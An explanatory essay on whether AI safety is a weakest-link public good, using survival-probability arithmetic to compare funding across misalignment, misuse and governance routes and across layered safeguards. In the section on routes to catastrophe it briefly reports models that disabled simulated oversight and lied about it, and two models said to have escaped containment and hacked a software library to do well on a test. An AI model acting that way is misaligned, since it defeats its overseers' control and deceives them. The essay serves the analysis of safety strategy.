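# Weakest links and complementarity in AI safety work

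## What does it mean to call AI safety a weakest-link good?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some of this work addresses everyday failures, such as chatbots that give bad medical advice. The rest aims to prevent catastrophe, meaning the deaths of a great many people or a lasting loss of humanity's ability to run its own affairs. Such a catastrophe could happen in several quite different ways, each with its own specialists.

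In economics, a weakest-link good benefits everyone only up to the level of its worst-supplied part. If AI safety is such a good, excellent work in one place cannot make up for a gap in another, and money should go to the gap. Before accepting this, we need to know what the links are. They might be the laboratories and countries that develop AI, or the separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

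### The routes to catastrophe

Here, a *route* is a distinct way AI could cause a catastrophe. Routes fall into three groups: misaligned systems, deliberate misuse and failures of governance.

A system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. This can happen without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such behavior is harmless in a game but more worrying in a system that can plan and act by itself. In other laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Later evidence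 comes from outside the laboratory. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of their constraints and hacked into Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI software, to steal information that would help them do well on a test.

In deliberate misuse, the system does what a user who intends harm wants it to do. According to Bengio and colleagues, one AI developer disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of a computer intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. Misuse to make weapons is more serious. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

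Failures of governance are a looser group. One is racing. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are skipping precautions. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on how incentives, market structure and public policy may determine whether developers put speed or safety first. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, the papers on racing largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and differ mainly over whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Another failure is the concentration of power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level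 AI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions.

Bengio and colleagues instead sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which include effects on jobs and on people's capacity to make their own choices. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) has a list that matches more closely: destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. It doesn't list racing separately, which is understandable because a race does most of its damage by making developers careless about misalignment and misuse. Racing is therefore partly a route of its own and partly a cause of trouble on the others.

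### Public goods and the island of Anarchia

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of its benefits and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, gives several examples. Ocean fish stocks are open to all, but they are not a public good because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest. Academic journals can serve any number of readers, but they don't qualify either because publishers can restrict access. A stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war meet both conditions.

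A low risk of AI catastrophe is also a public good. The computing power, research money and skilled people needed to produce it often are not, because they are scarce and whoever controls them can withhold them. A company that makes its systems safer bears the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it is tempted to spend less than its share and rely on others' efforts. Economists call this free-riding, and Blomquist and colleagues expect it to leave the world with too little safety.

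The older theory of public goods assumed that contributions add up. If ten people each give a pound to a fund, the fund holds ten pounds. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can also combine in other ways. His example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where the sea may rise. Each inhabitant can build a dyke along their own stretch of shore. Water that comes over the lowest dyke floods the whole island, so everyone has only as much protection as that dyke gives. In symbols, G = min{g₁, g₂, ...}, where G is everyone's level of protection and each g is the height of one islander's dyke.

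Suppose three islanders have dykes of one, two and five metres. The island is safe against only one metre of water, so four metres of the tallest dyke are wasted.

If the islanders instead build a single wall together and spread their earth evenly along it, only the total amount matters. If each of them builds a complete ring around the island, one inside another, the sea has to get over the tallest ring, and the shorter ones add no protection. Hirshleifer called this last case "best shot". It fits searches where the community needs only one success, such as the search for a vaccine.

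| Rule | What the islanders build | Protection from efforts of 1, 2 and 5 | Whose extra unit helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | One shared wall | 8 | Anyone's |
| Minimum (weakest link) | Each their own stretch of coast | 1 | Only that of the islander at 1 |
| Maximum (best shot) | Each a full ring around the island | 5 | Only that of the islander at 5 |

Hirshleifer and later Hal Varian worked out how the rule also affects who has a reason to contribute at all. The last column is the most relevant one for deciding what is worth funding.

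Two kinds of work are *complements* if progress on one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* if it makes the other less valuable. The locks on a house's front and back doors are complements, because a good lock on the front door adds little security until the back door is locked too. A second bolt on the front door is a substitute for the first, because it adds less the better the first bolt is. Dykes in nested rings are also substitutes, but dykes on separate stretches of coast are an extreme case of complements, because adding a metre to the higher dyke is worth nothing until the lower one catches up.

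Anarchia has become the standard illustration of a weakest-link good, alongside convoys that sail at the speed of the slowest ship and pretty villages that one eyesore spoils. Brooks thinks it a bad one, because an islander can wall himself off from his neighbours. On a square island with two inhabitants, one owning the western half and the other the eastern half, each has a shoreline as long as two sides of the square. If the western owner worries that his neighbour will be careless, he can build a third length of wall down the middle and stay dry whatever happens in the east. He has to build half as much wall again, but the lowest dyke no longer determines how much protection everyone gets. If the eastern owner then protects his own coast, the two of them will have built five lengths of wall where four along the coast would have been enough. On this account cooperation saves the islanders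 one length of wall, whereas in the usual telling it prevents a flood. The objection leaves the minimum rule itself intact, but shows that the rule needs a condition the story omits, which is that nobody can retreat behind a private wall.

### Links as actors and links as routes

On Anarchia the links are people. One claim about AI treats laboratories and countries as the links, so the world is only as safe as the least careful of them. If a single developer trains a dangerous system without precautions, the precautions of the others may not help much. A second claim treats the links as routes to harm, so the world is only as safe as its least guarded route. Even if alignment were perfect, a terrorist could still give orders to an obedient system, and perfect screening of users would not stop a system that disobeys all of them.

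It is easy to move from one claim to the other without noticing, because both are plausible and both fit the picture of a chain. Bengio makes both points in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. His point about routes is that knowing how to control an AI would not stop people from abusing it, and his point about actors is that accidents have to be avoided everywhere on the planet.

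To state the claim about routes formally, let the *survival probability* of a route be the chance that it does not lead to catastrophe. Write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the survival probabilities of three routes and S for the overall probability of survival. Under the weakest-link rule, S = min(s₁, s₂, s₃). Many people who argue this way would, if pressed, multiply the three numbers instead of taking the smallest, which gives a milder kind of dependence.

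The claims differ in practice because they differ in who controls the links. When the links are actors, each actor controls only its own. An islander on Anarchia builds only on their own shore, a cautious laboratory cannot run its rival's safety tests, and the British parliament cannot pass laws for China. Anyone worried about the least careful actor therefore has to get somebody else to act, through persuasion, payment, treaties or threats, and an actor already above the minimum has a reason to stop building. When the links are routes, a single funder can work on several of them. A foundation with ten million dollars can spend it on alignment research, on screening orders for synthetic DNA so that would-be attackers cannot buy the makings of a pathogen, or on people who draft AI legislation, and it can move the money next year. It doesn't need a rival's consent, but it does need to know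 which route is the least guarded, because it has a reason to build elsewhere if the route it funds is above the minimum.

A small grid shows how the two claims can identify the same gap but lead to different advice. It gives invented scores, out of ten, for how well each of two laboratories guards against two of the routes.

| | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 8 | 3 |
| Laboratory B | 5 | 6 |

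The lowest score is A's 3 for misuse. Someone comparing actors (the rows) would conclude that A is the problem, since A's worst score is below B's worst, while someone comparing routes (the columns) would conclude that misuse is the problem. Acting on either conclusion can leave the 3 unchanged. General pressure on A to "take safety seriously" might lead it to raise its 8 instead, and a grant for research on misuse might produce an excellent filter that B installs and A ignores.

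The statement that any funder can pay for any link is nearly true of research. It is less true of putting the research to use, which is up to the laboratories, and least true of governance, where a funder can pay for the drafting of a law but only a legislature can pass it. For adoption and governance, the two claims therefore partly overlap.

The Oxford paper is about actors, and in it Blomquist and colleagues sort parts of AI safety under the three rules rather than putting the whole field under one. They place shared standards for assessing safety under "aggregate efforts", the sum rule, and compare this to the phase-out of ozone-depleting gases, which needed both the countries that made the gases and the countries that used them. Fundamental advances, such as those in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified), fall under "single best-shot". Everyone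 can use a discovery once someone has made it, so it makes sense to concentrate resources. Their "weakest link" category covers basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger all the others, much as an outbreak in one country can cross borders.

This classification seems sensible, though its boundaries aren't sharp. In discussing the sum rule, the paper also warns of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to wherever the rules are lightest. If that happened on a large scale, the laxest country would largely set the standard for everyone, and shared standards would look more like a weakest-link good too. However, the paper also observes that most of the risk may originate in a handful of countries, so the number of links that matter at present could be quite small. Overall safety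 may also be worse than the weakest link suggests, since systems from careful developers can still collude, or fail together because they share components. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found only six papers on this problem that connect the safety and ethics literatures.

In the paper, the weakest links are jurisdictions, and the disease comparison supports a claim about jurisdictions. Classifying AI safety this way doesn't imply that work on misalignment becomes more valuable when somebody else guards against misuse. Anyone who cites the paper to justify spreading money across such risks needs a separate argument.

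Even for actors, it remains an open question whether a careful country can build a wall down the middle, as Brooks asked about Anarchia. To some extent it can. Bengio and colleagues list measures that help a society absorb and recover from AI-related shocks, such as strengthening critical infrastructure, and a government can harden its own hospitals and power grid against AI-assisted hacking whatever its neighbours do. It is much harder to think of a national defence that would hold against an engineered pandemic, or against an AI system that had escaped human control and was copying itself across borders. The least careful actor probably matters more for those threats than for hacking.

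## How does the value of work on one route depend on the others?

Misalignment, misuse and bad governance look more like separate hazards, each of which the world has to get past, than like links in a chain. The usual way to combine the chances of surviving separate hazards is to multiply them. Suppose a foundation can raise the chance of survival on any one route by ten percentage points. Under the weakest-link rule, it should pick the route with the lowest chance and ignore the rest. Multiplication also makes the value of work on one route depend on the state of the others, but it matters for different decisions than the weakest-link rule suggests.

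### Multiplying the survival probabilities

Take three routes with survival probabilities s₁, s₂ and s₃, and assume that they are independent, so that whether one catastrophe happens has no bearing on the chance of the others. The world has to survive all three, which gives the product rule:

S = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Independence is a strong assumption. Racing between developers, for example, makes both misalignment and misuse more likely. But assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic, and most of what follows requires it to hold only approximately.

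If s₁ rises by a small amount x, overall survival goes from s₁s₂s₃ to (s₁ + x)s₂s₃, a gain of x × s₂ × s₃ (in calculus, ∂S/∂s₁ = s₂s₃). The gain is the size of the improvement times the chance that neither of the other routes leads to catastrophe. Preventing a disaster with misaligned AI achieves little in the cases where an engineered pandemic would have killed everyone anyway. Work on different routes is therefore complementary, since raising s₂ or s₃ increases the gain from work on the first route.

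An extra point on the first route is worth the same whether s₁ is 10% or 80%. The least guarded route is still the best place for an extra point, because the gain is multiplied by the values for the other routes, and their product is largest when the lowest value is left out.

If the three survival probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, then S = 0.09. Raising the first by ten percentage points brings S to 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, a gain of 0.01. The same increase adds 0.018 on the second route and 0.045 on the third. If someone then closes the third route completely, so that s₃ = 1, S rises to 0.45. Ten points on the first route now add 0.05, five times as much as before, although nothing about the first route has changed.

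Because the chances of surviving separate catastrophes multiply, a small improvement in one can do more good than a much larger improvement in another. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%). The five-point gain does more good than the forty-point gain because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by more than two.

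For most risks that people manage, the value of reducing one doesn't depend on the others. If a firm loses one of its two warehouses to fire, it still has the other, so it can add up its expected losses, and lowering the fire risk at one is worth the same whatever happens at the other. Existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects, are different because the first catastrophe leaves almost nothing more to lose. After that, as Elga and colleagues point out, it matters much less which others happen too.

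### Choosing between two routes when a third improves

Under the product rule, a funder has little reason to monitor all the routes and shift money between them as any one of them improves.

The easiest way to see why is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log S = log s₁ + log s₂ + log s₃

Work on the first or second route changes only that route's term. In the example, a ten-point improvement on the first route (from 0.9 to 1.0) raises S by 11%, and one on the second (from 0.5 to 0.6) raises it by 20%. These percentages are the same whether s₃ is 0.2 or 1, but the absolute gains are not. Raising s₃ from 0.2 to 1 increases S from 0.09 to 0.45, so the gain from the first route grows from 0.01 to 0.05 and the gain from the second grows from 0.018 to 0.09. The second route's gain is 1.8 times the first's in both cases.

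So an improvement in governance doesn't change whether a funder should choose alignment research or screening for misuse, but it can change whether the funder should choose AI safety over something else. Suppose a foundation's staff can work only on the first two routes, and it thinks that spending the same money on malaria nets is as good as adding three percentage points to overall survival. Today it should buy the nets, because its best option in AI safety adds only 1.8 points. Once somebody has closed the third route, that option adds nine points, so the foundation should choose it instead. Complementarity under the product rule is therefore mainly a reason to put more into AI safety as a whole when part of it is going well, or less when part of it looks hopeless.

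This result applies only to the first two routes. Progress on the third route changes how it compares with them. At s₃ = 0.2, a point on the third route is worth 4.5 times as much as a point on the first. At s₃ = 0.5, it is worth 1.8 times as much, the same as a point on the second route. Above 0.5, the second route is the better choice.

The result also assumes that progress on the third route doesn't change how much progress a given grant buys on the others. That may well be false for governance. A law requiring developers to adopt proven safety techniques would make each new alignment technique do more good, because more laboratories would use it. If the same law did little for the screening of DNA orders, alignment research would become more valuable relative to screening. The product rule would still hold, but a grant for alignment would buy more points of s₁. An argument of this kind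 needs evidence about how the two kinds of work help each other in practice, and the fact that both routes have to be blocked doesn't provide it.

### Under the weakest-link rule

The table shows how much S rises under each rule when one route gains ten points, first with the survival probabilities at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, then with the third route closed.

| Ten more points on | Product rule, now | Product rule, third route closed | Weakest-link rule, now | Weakest-link rule, third route closed |
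|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (0.9) | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Route 2 (0.5) | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Route 3 (0.2) | 0.045 | none needed | 0.10 | none needed |

Here the third route does affect the choice between the other two. At present, improving either of them adds nothing to overall survival. Once s₃ passes 0.5, the second route becomes the bottleneck, and only improvements to it raise overall survival. If a funder raises the third route by forty points, from 0.2 to 0.6, overall survival rises by only thirty points, and the last ten add nothing until somebody improves the second route. Under this rule, a funder has to follow progress on every route and be ready to move money between them.

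Cost also matters differently under the two rules. Under the product rule, a point on the first route is worth a bit more than a fifth of a point on the third, so the first route is the better buy if a point on the third costs more than 4.5 times as much. Under the weakest-link rule, the first route is never the better buy, however cheap its points are. The claim that all work away from the bottleneck wastes money therefore depends on the weakest-link rule and doesn't follow from the product rule.

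The exact weakest-link rule is hard to defend for the chances of separate catastrophes. With the numbers above, it puts overall survival at 0.2, which requires that the first and second catastrophes happen only when the third does too. Some overlap is plausible, since a careless world will tend to be careless about several things at once, and it would put the chance of survival between the two rules' estimates. Complete overlap is much less plausible, so the product rule seems the better starting point for routes, even if the weakest-link rule suits Anarchia's dykes.

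### When the risks are small

The example has a 91% chance of catastrophe in it. With lower risks the interaction between routes shrinks, and it shrinks quickly.

Write r₁ and r₂ for the risks on two routes, so that s₁ = 1 − r₁ and s₂ = 1 − r₂. Then

S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) = 1 − r₁ − r₂ + r₁r₂

The two routes interact only through the last term, r₁r₂. If both risks are 10%, this term is one percentage point, while the two risks add up to twenty. Cutting the first risk by a small amount x raises the overall probability of survival by x(1 − r₂), or 0.9x here, and eliminating the second risk would increase that gain only to x. For most purposes, a funder could ignore the interaction and add up the reductions in risk.

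The advantage of working on the less guarded route also shrinks when all the risks are small. Suppose two routes have survival probabilities of 90% and 99%. Raising the first by a small amount x adds 0.99x to the overall survival probability, and raising the second by x adds 0.90x, so improving the first is 10% better. If the first route stood at 80% instead, improving it would be about 24% better. In the earlier example, where the survival probabilities ran from 0.9 down to 0.2, the advantage was 350%. Nobody can estimate a grant's effect to within 10%, so when all the risks are below a tenth, the cost of each point of risk reduction will nearly always determine which route to fund.

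The philosopher Toby Ord notes in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, that these effects make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. His own estimates are somewhat higher. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI, mostly from systems whose goals conflict with human flourishing, and at one in six from all sources. If the risks are independent, humanity then has about a 93% chance of surviving everything other than AI, and removing all of the other risks would make work on AI only 8% more valuable.

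The ratio of two risks' probabilities is a cruder measure than the product rule, but it is often accurate enough for choosing which risk to work on. *A Critique of The Precipice* divides a one in six chance of extinction from rogue AI by a one in 100,000 chance from an asteroid, and concludes that eliminating the AI risk would be at least 17,000 times as valuable. The product rule gives about 20,000, a difference that wouldn't change any sensible decision between the two.

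The interaction matters more when estimates of the risk are higher. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites a median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 estimate of a 50% chance of civilizational collapse by 2100. If two equally dangerous routes left an overall survival chance of 50%, the chance of surviving each would be about 71%, and closing one would make work on the other 41% more valuable.

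Closing all the other routes multiplies the value of work on one route by 1 divided by the others' combined survival probability. Consider two funders who both accept the product rule and see three routes. One puts the survival probability of each route at 97%, so closing two of them would make work on the third about 6% more valuable. The other puts it at 40%, so closing two would make work on the third more than six times as valuable. The first funder can treat the routes as separate problems and lose almost nothing, while the second has to care a great deal about what everybody else is doing. Even among people who agree on the arithmetic, how much complementarity matters therefore depends mostly on how high they think the risks are.

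Pessimism about one route also lowers the value of work on the others. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe from misalignment should value work on misuse at a tenth of what it would be worth if that catastrophe were certain to be avoided. That person might turn down a good grant application on DNA screening without doubting any of its claims.

### Risk in later centuries

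A civilization that survives this century will still face risks in later ones. Those risks act a little like another route, and they lower the value of present safety work in much the same way.

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets this out for risks that vary over time. Let r₁ be the risk of extinction in the first period and v₁ the value of living through that period, and so on for later ones. The expected value of the future is

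(1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + ...

Every term has the factor (1 − r₁), so lowering r₁ by x adds x times [v₁ + (1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + ...]. The sum in brackets is what the future is worth to a civilization that survives the first period, and it depends on every risk except the first. As Muñoz Morán explains, if the background risk is always high, humanity should expect to go extinct soon anyway, so avoiding any one risk is worth less than it seems.

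The simplest version, which Thorstad takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century the same value v and the same risk r. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries of value if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Surviving this century is worth v/r, so cutting this century's risk by x is worth xv/r. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth half a century of value if the risk is 0.2% per century, but a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20%.

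That comparison may be unfair, since a tenth of a percentage point may be much easier to remove from a large risk than from a small one. Thorstad also considers cutting this century's risk by a fraction f of its present level. The level of risk then cancels out, and the cut is worth fv. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century, because the first removes ten times as much risk but protects a future about a tenth as long. If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, high risk lowers the value of safety work even on this measure. For example, if value grows linearly, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century at 20% risk and fifty centuries at 0.2%.

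The same effect can change how safety work compares with other causes. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk of biological catastrophe. In one of their three models, the programme costs between $18 and $50 per year of life saved, well below the roughly $100 that Thorstad gives for the best work in global health. But the calculation leaves out all non-biological risks. If the total risk is 1% per century, including them leaves the cost unchanged, but if it is 20%, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. Because the programme is assumed to reduce biological risk in every century, the cost per year of life saved grows roughly with the square of the total risk, so a risk 20 times as high makes it about 400 times as high.

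Thorstad calls the general result a "dialectical flip". People who want more spent on reducing existential risk tend to argue that the risk is high, and their critics tend to argue that it is low. Without a further assumption, each side's argument may support the other side's conclusion.

Thorstad's simple model uses the same number for the risk now and the risk later, but the two have opposite effects on the value of safety work. If this century's risk is r₀, every later century's is r, and each century is worth v, then removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × r₀ × v/r. This value rises with r₀ and falls as r rises. Someone who thinks the risk is high now can therefore still make a strong case for safety work if they expect it to be low afterwards.

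This combination is known as the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad works out how strong its assumptions must be. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period, and a project cuts that risk by a tenth in the present century only. If the peril lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the project is worth 160 centuries. If the risk drops only to 1%, the project is worth 1.6 centuries. If the peril lasts twenty centuries before the risk drops to 0.01%, it is worth three centuries. The project is enormously valuable only if the perilous period is short and the period after it is very safe.

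Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, more safety spending by richer societies, or settling other planets will end the danger to humanity. He leaves aside the argument that AI might end it, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. That argument is the most important one for AI safety, and probably the one on which skeptics and believers disagree most.

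Later risk usually doesn't affect the choice between routes, because it scales the value of surviving this century equally whether that survival comes from alignment research or from screening for misuse. The exception is work that also affects later risk. Muñoz Morán contrasts a law restricting computing power for AI, which the next government might repeal after five years, with an asteroid shield that could last for thousands of years. If a well-aligned AI would keep later centuries safe, alignment research has an advantage over DNA screening, because it reduces risk in those centuries as well as in this one.

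## Do safeguards within one route combine as the routes themselves do?

So far each route has had a single survival probability, as if it had only one safeguard. In practice, developers put several on the same route. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), they combine measures in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release, to limit the damage when one fails. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives the example of a developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests, then passes its inputs and outputs through filters. Engineers call this strategy *defence in depth* and the individual safeguards *layers*.

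Safeguards within one route combine in the opposite way to the routes themselves. The world is safe only if every route is blocked, but one working safeguard is enough to block a route. Work on different routes is therefore complementary, as the product rule implies, while safeguards on the same route are substitutes, because a better filter reduces the value of refusal training. This assumes that safeguards fail independently, and there is a good deal of evidence that they often don't.

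### Series and parallel systems

A *series* system works only if all its parts work, like an old string of Christmas lights that goes dark when one bulb dies. A *parallel* system works as long as any of its parts does, like an aircraft that can fly on either of its two engines. If two independent parts work with probabilities p₁ and p₂, a series of them works with probability h = p₁ × p₂, as in the product rule. A parallel pair fails only if both parts fail, so it works with probability

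h = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In 1969 Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed measuring a part's importance by how much the system's reliability changes per small change in the part's own reliability (∂h/∂p, where h is the system's reliability and p is the part's). Rausand's lecture slides on reliability theory, *Component Importance*, show that this equals the probability that the part is critical, meaning that the system works if the part does and fails if it doesn't. As with routes, a part's importance on this measure doesn't depend on its own reliability.

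In a series system, a part is critical when all the others work, so an extra point of reliability helps most on the least guarded route. In a parallel pair, a part is critical when the other has failed, so the importance of part 1 is 1 − p₂. If one part works 90% of the time and the other 60%, an extra point of reliability in the worse part adds 0.1 points to the pair's reliability, while an extra point in the better part adds 0.4. Rausand therefore recommends improving the weakest component of a series system and the strongest component of a parallel one.

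The advice to improve the more reliable part of a parallel system follows from when each part is needed. The system often depends on that part alone, because the less reliable one often fails. Improving the less reliable part seldom makes a difference, since it is needed only when the more reliable one fails.

AI safety combines series and parallel structures, since the routes are in series and each has parallel layers. Rausand analyzes a small system of this kind, in which one part is in series with a parallel pair. The importance of either part in the pair is the probability that the series part works times the probability that the other part in the pair fails. A layer of AI safety is therefore worth more when the other routes are safer, and less when the other layers on its own route are better.

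### Two layers on one route

Suppose somebody is certain to try to use an AI system for a catastrophic attack. Refusal training has a 0.3 probability of failing to stop the attempt, and an output filter has a 0.2 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the route's survival probability is 0.94.

Halving the failure rate of refusal training, to 0.15, cuts the route's risk by three percentage points, from 6% to 3%. If the filter's failure rate were already half as high, the risk would start at 3%, and the same improvement in refusal training would cut it by only 1.5 points.

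Progress on one layer of a route is therefore a reason to move money to other routes, unless the remaining work on the first route has become much cheaper. If the misuse and misalignment routes each have two layers like these and a 6% risk, halving the failure rate of any one of the four layers at first adds 2.8 percentage points to overall survival. Once the misuse filter fails half as often, halving the failure rate of refusal training on that route adds only 1.4 points, while halving the failure rate of either misalignment layer adds 2.9.

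A safeguard counts as a parallel layer only if it can stop the catastrophe by itself. A monitor that raises an alarm can't do that, because somebody has to respond. If the monitor detects 90% of attacks and the staff stop 80% of those it detects, monitor and staff together form one layer that stops 72% of attacks. The two are in series, so adding a point to the staff's success rate helps more than adding one to the monitor's. Help Net Security also mentions provenance tags and watermarks, which help people review an incident afterwards. These may be useful after a small incident, but they aren't a layer against the first large one.

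### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use the same structure for extinction from any cause. They distinguish three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending the species. An engineered virus, for example, would have to get released, spread around the world despite efforts to contain it, and then reach even submarine crews and isolated peoples or prevent the survivors from recovering. The probability of extinction is

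p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience.

Since g and e are conditional probabilities, this formula doesn't require independence. If the pathogens that get past prevention tend to be hard to contain, g is higher. But g is also harder to estimate, because success against ordinary outbreaks may be weak evidence about the ones that prevention couldn't stop.

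With invented values of c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.2, the probability of extinction is 1%. Halving any one of the three lowers it to 0.5%, because they are multiplied together. Cutting five percentage points from c also lowers it to 0.5%, but the same cut lowers it only to 0.75% if made to e and 0.9% if made to g. As Birnbaum's measure would predict, a one-point cut helps most on prevention, the most reliable layer. However, five points is half of c and only a tenth of g, and the last few points of a small failure rate are usually the hardest to remove. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relative changes, by asking which of the three probabilities one can halve the most times.

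By that standard, the strongest layer loses its advantage, and all the layers on a route are equally worth improving. Among routes, the weakest is the best one to improve on both measures, because halving the risk on the most dangerous route raises overall survival more than halving the risk on any other.

Some probabilities are very hard to halve. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe at all, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on response and divide the money between deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Another of their examples is an AI that improves itself rapidly and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They note that a deliberate agent may anticipate survival plans. This suggests that resilience is the layer where spending helps least against misaligned AI, whereas shelters could at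 least help in a pandemic. Resilience also matters less to anyone whose main aim is to prevent billions of deaths, because most of those deaths will have happened by the time it is needed.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three layers if each has a reasonable chance of stopping a risk and the budget is large. The first money spent on a layer pays for the easiest improvements, so after a while another layer offers more per pound. A small budget may run out before that happens. Diminishing returns can therefore justify spreading money across layers even though the layers are substitutes, just as they can for unrelated projects.

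They leave out interactions between layers, although they give an example of one. Travel restrictions during a pandemic strengthen the response but might slow research on a treatment and so weaken resilience.

### When layers fail together

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss events that weaken several defences but couldn't cause extinction on their own. They compare these to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The airport normally kept taxiing planes and departing planes on separate routes. That day it couldn't, because it was overcrowded with planes diverted from another airport after a terrorist attack there.

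The same kind of event could defeat both layers in the misuse example. A developer racing to beat a competitor might release a model with its refusal training unfinished and its filter untested. Suppose there is a 5% chance of something like this, on top of the layers' separate failures. The route then fails with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.107

or 10.7% instead of 6%. Three such routes in series would survive about 71% of the time (0.893³), compared with 83% (0.94³) if the layers were fully independent.

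The 5% event acts like an extra part in series with the whole set of layers, so the route holds with probability 0.95 × 0.94. More layers can improve only the 0.94. If all three layers were independent, a third layer with a 10% failure rate would cut the risk from 6% to 0.6%. If the event defeats this layer too, the risk is still 5.6%, and no number of further layers can bring it below 5%. If the layers failed only through the shared event, they would amount to a single link, however many there were.

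Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure, in its usual form, doesn't apply when failures have a common cause. Treating the cause as a separate part solves this, but only if someone has identified it. In the example, cutting the chance of the rushed release by one percentage point reduces the route's risk by 0.94 points, while cutting the filter's failure rate by one point reduces it by 0.285. Preventing the rushed release is therefore the better investment unless it costs more than about 3.3 times as much per point.

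Causes shared between routes have the opposite effect and raise overall survival. If a single event with a 5% chance would defeat the layers on all three routes at once, overall survival is 79%, compared with 71% for three separate events, because catastrophes that share a cause tend to happen together and leave more cases with no catastrophe at all. Within a route, a shared cause lowers survival because it removes the backup layer when it is needed.

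### Do alignment techniques share their weaknesses?

Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail one time in ten billion if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, all ten would fail one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Dung and Mai (2025) use this comparison in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to ask how far the main AI alignment techniques fail under the same conditions.

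They examine seven techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI rates the answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and the results help train a stronger AI. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

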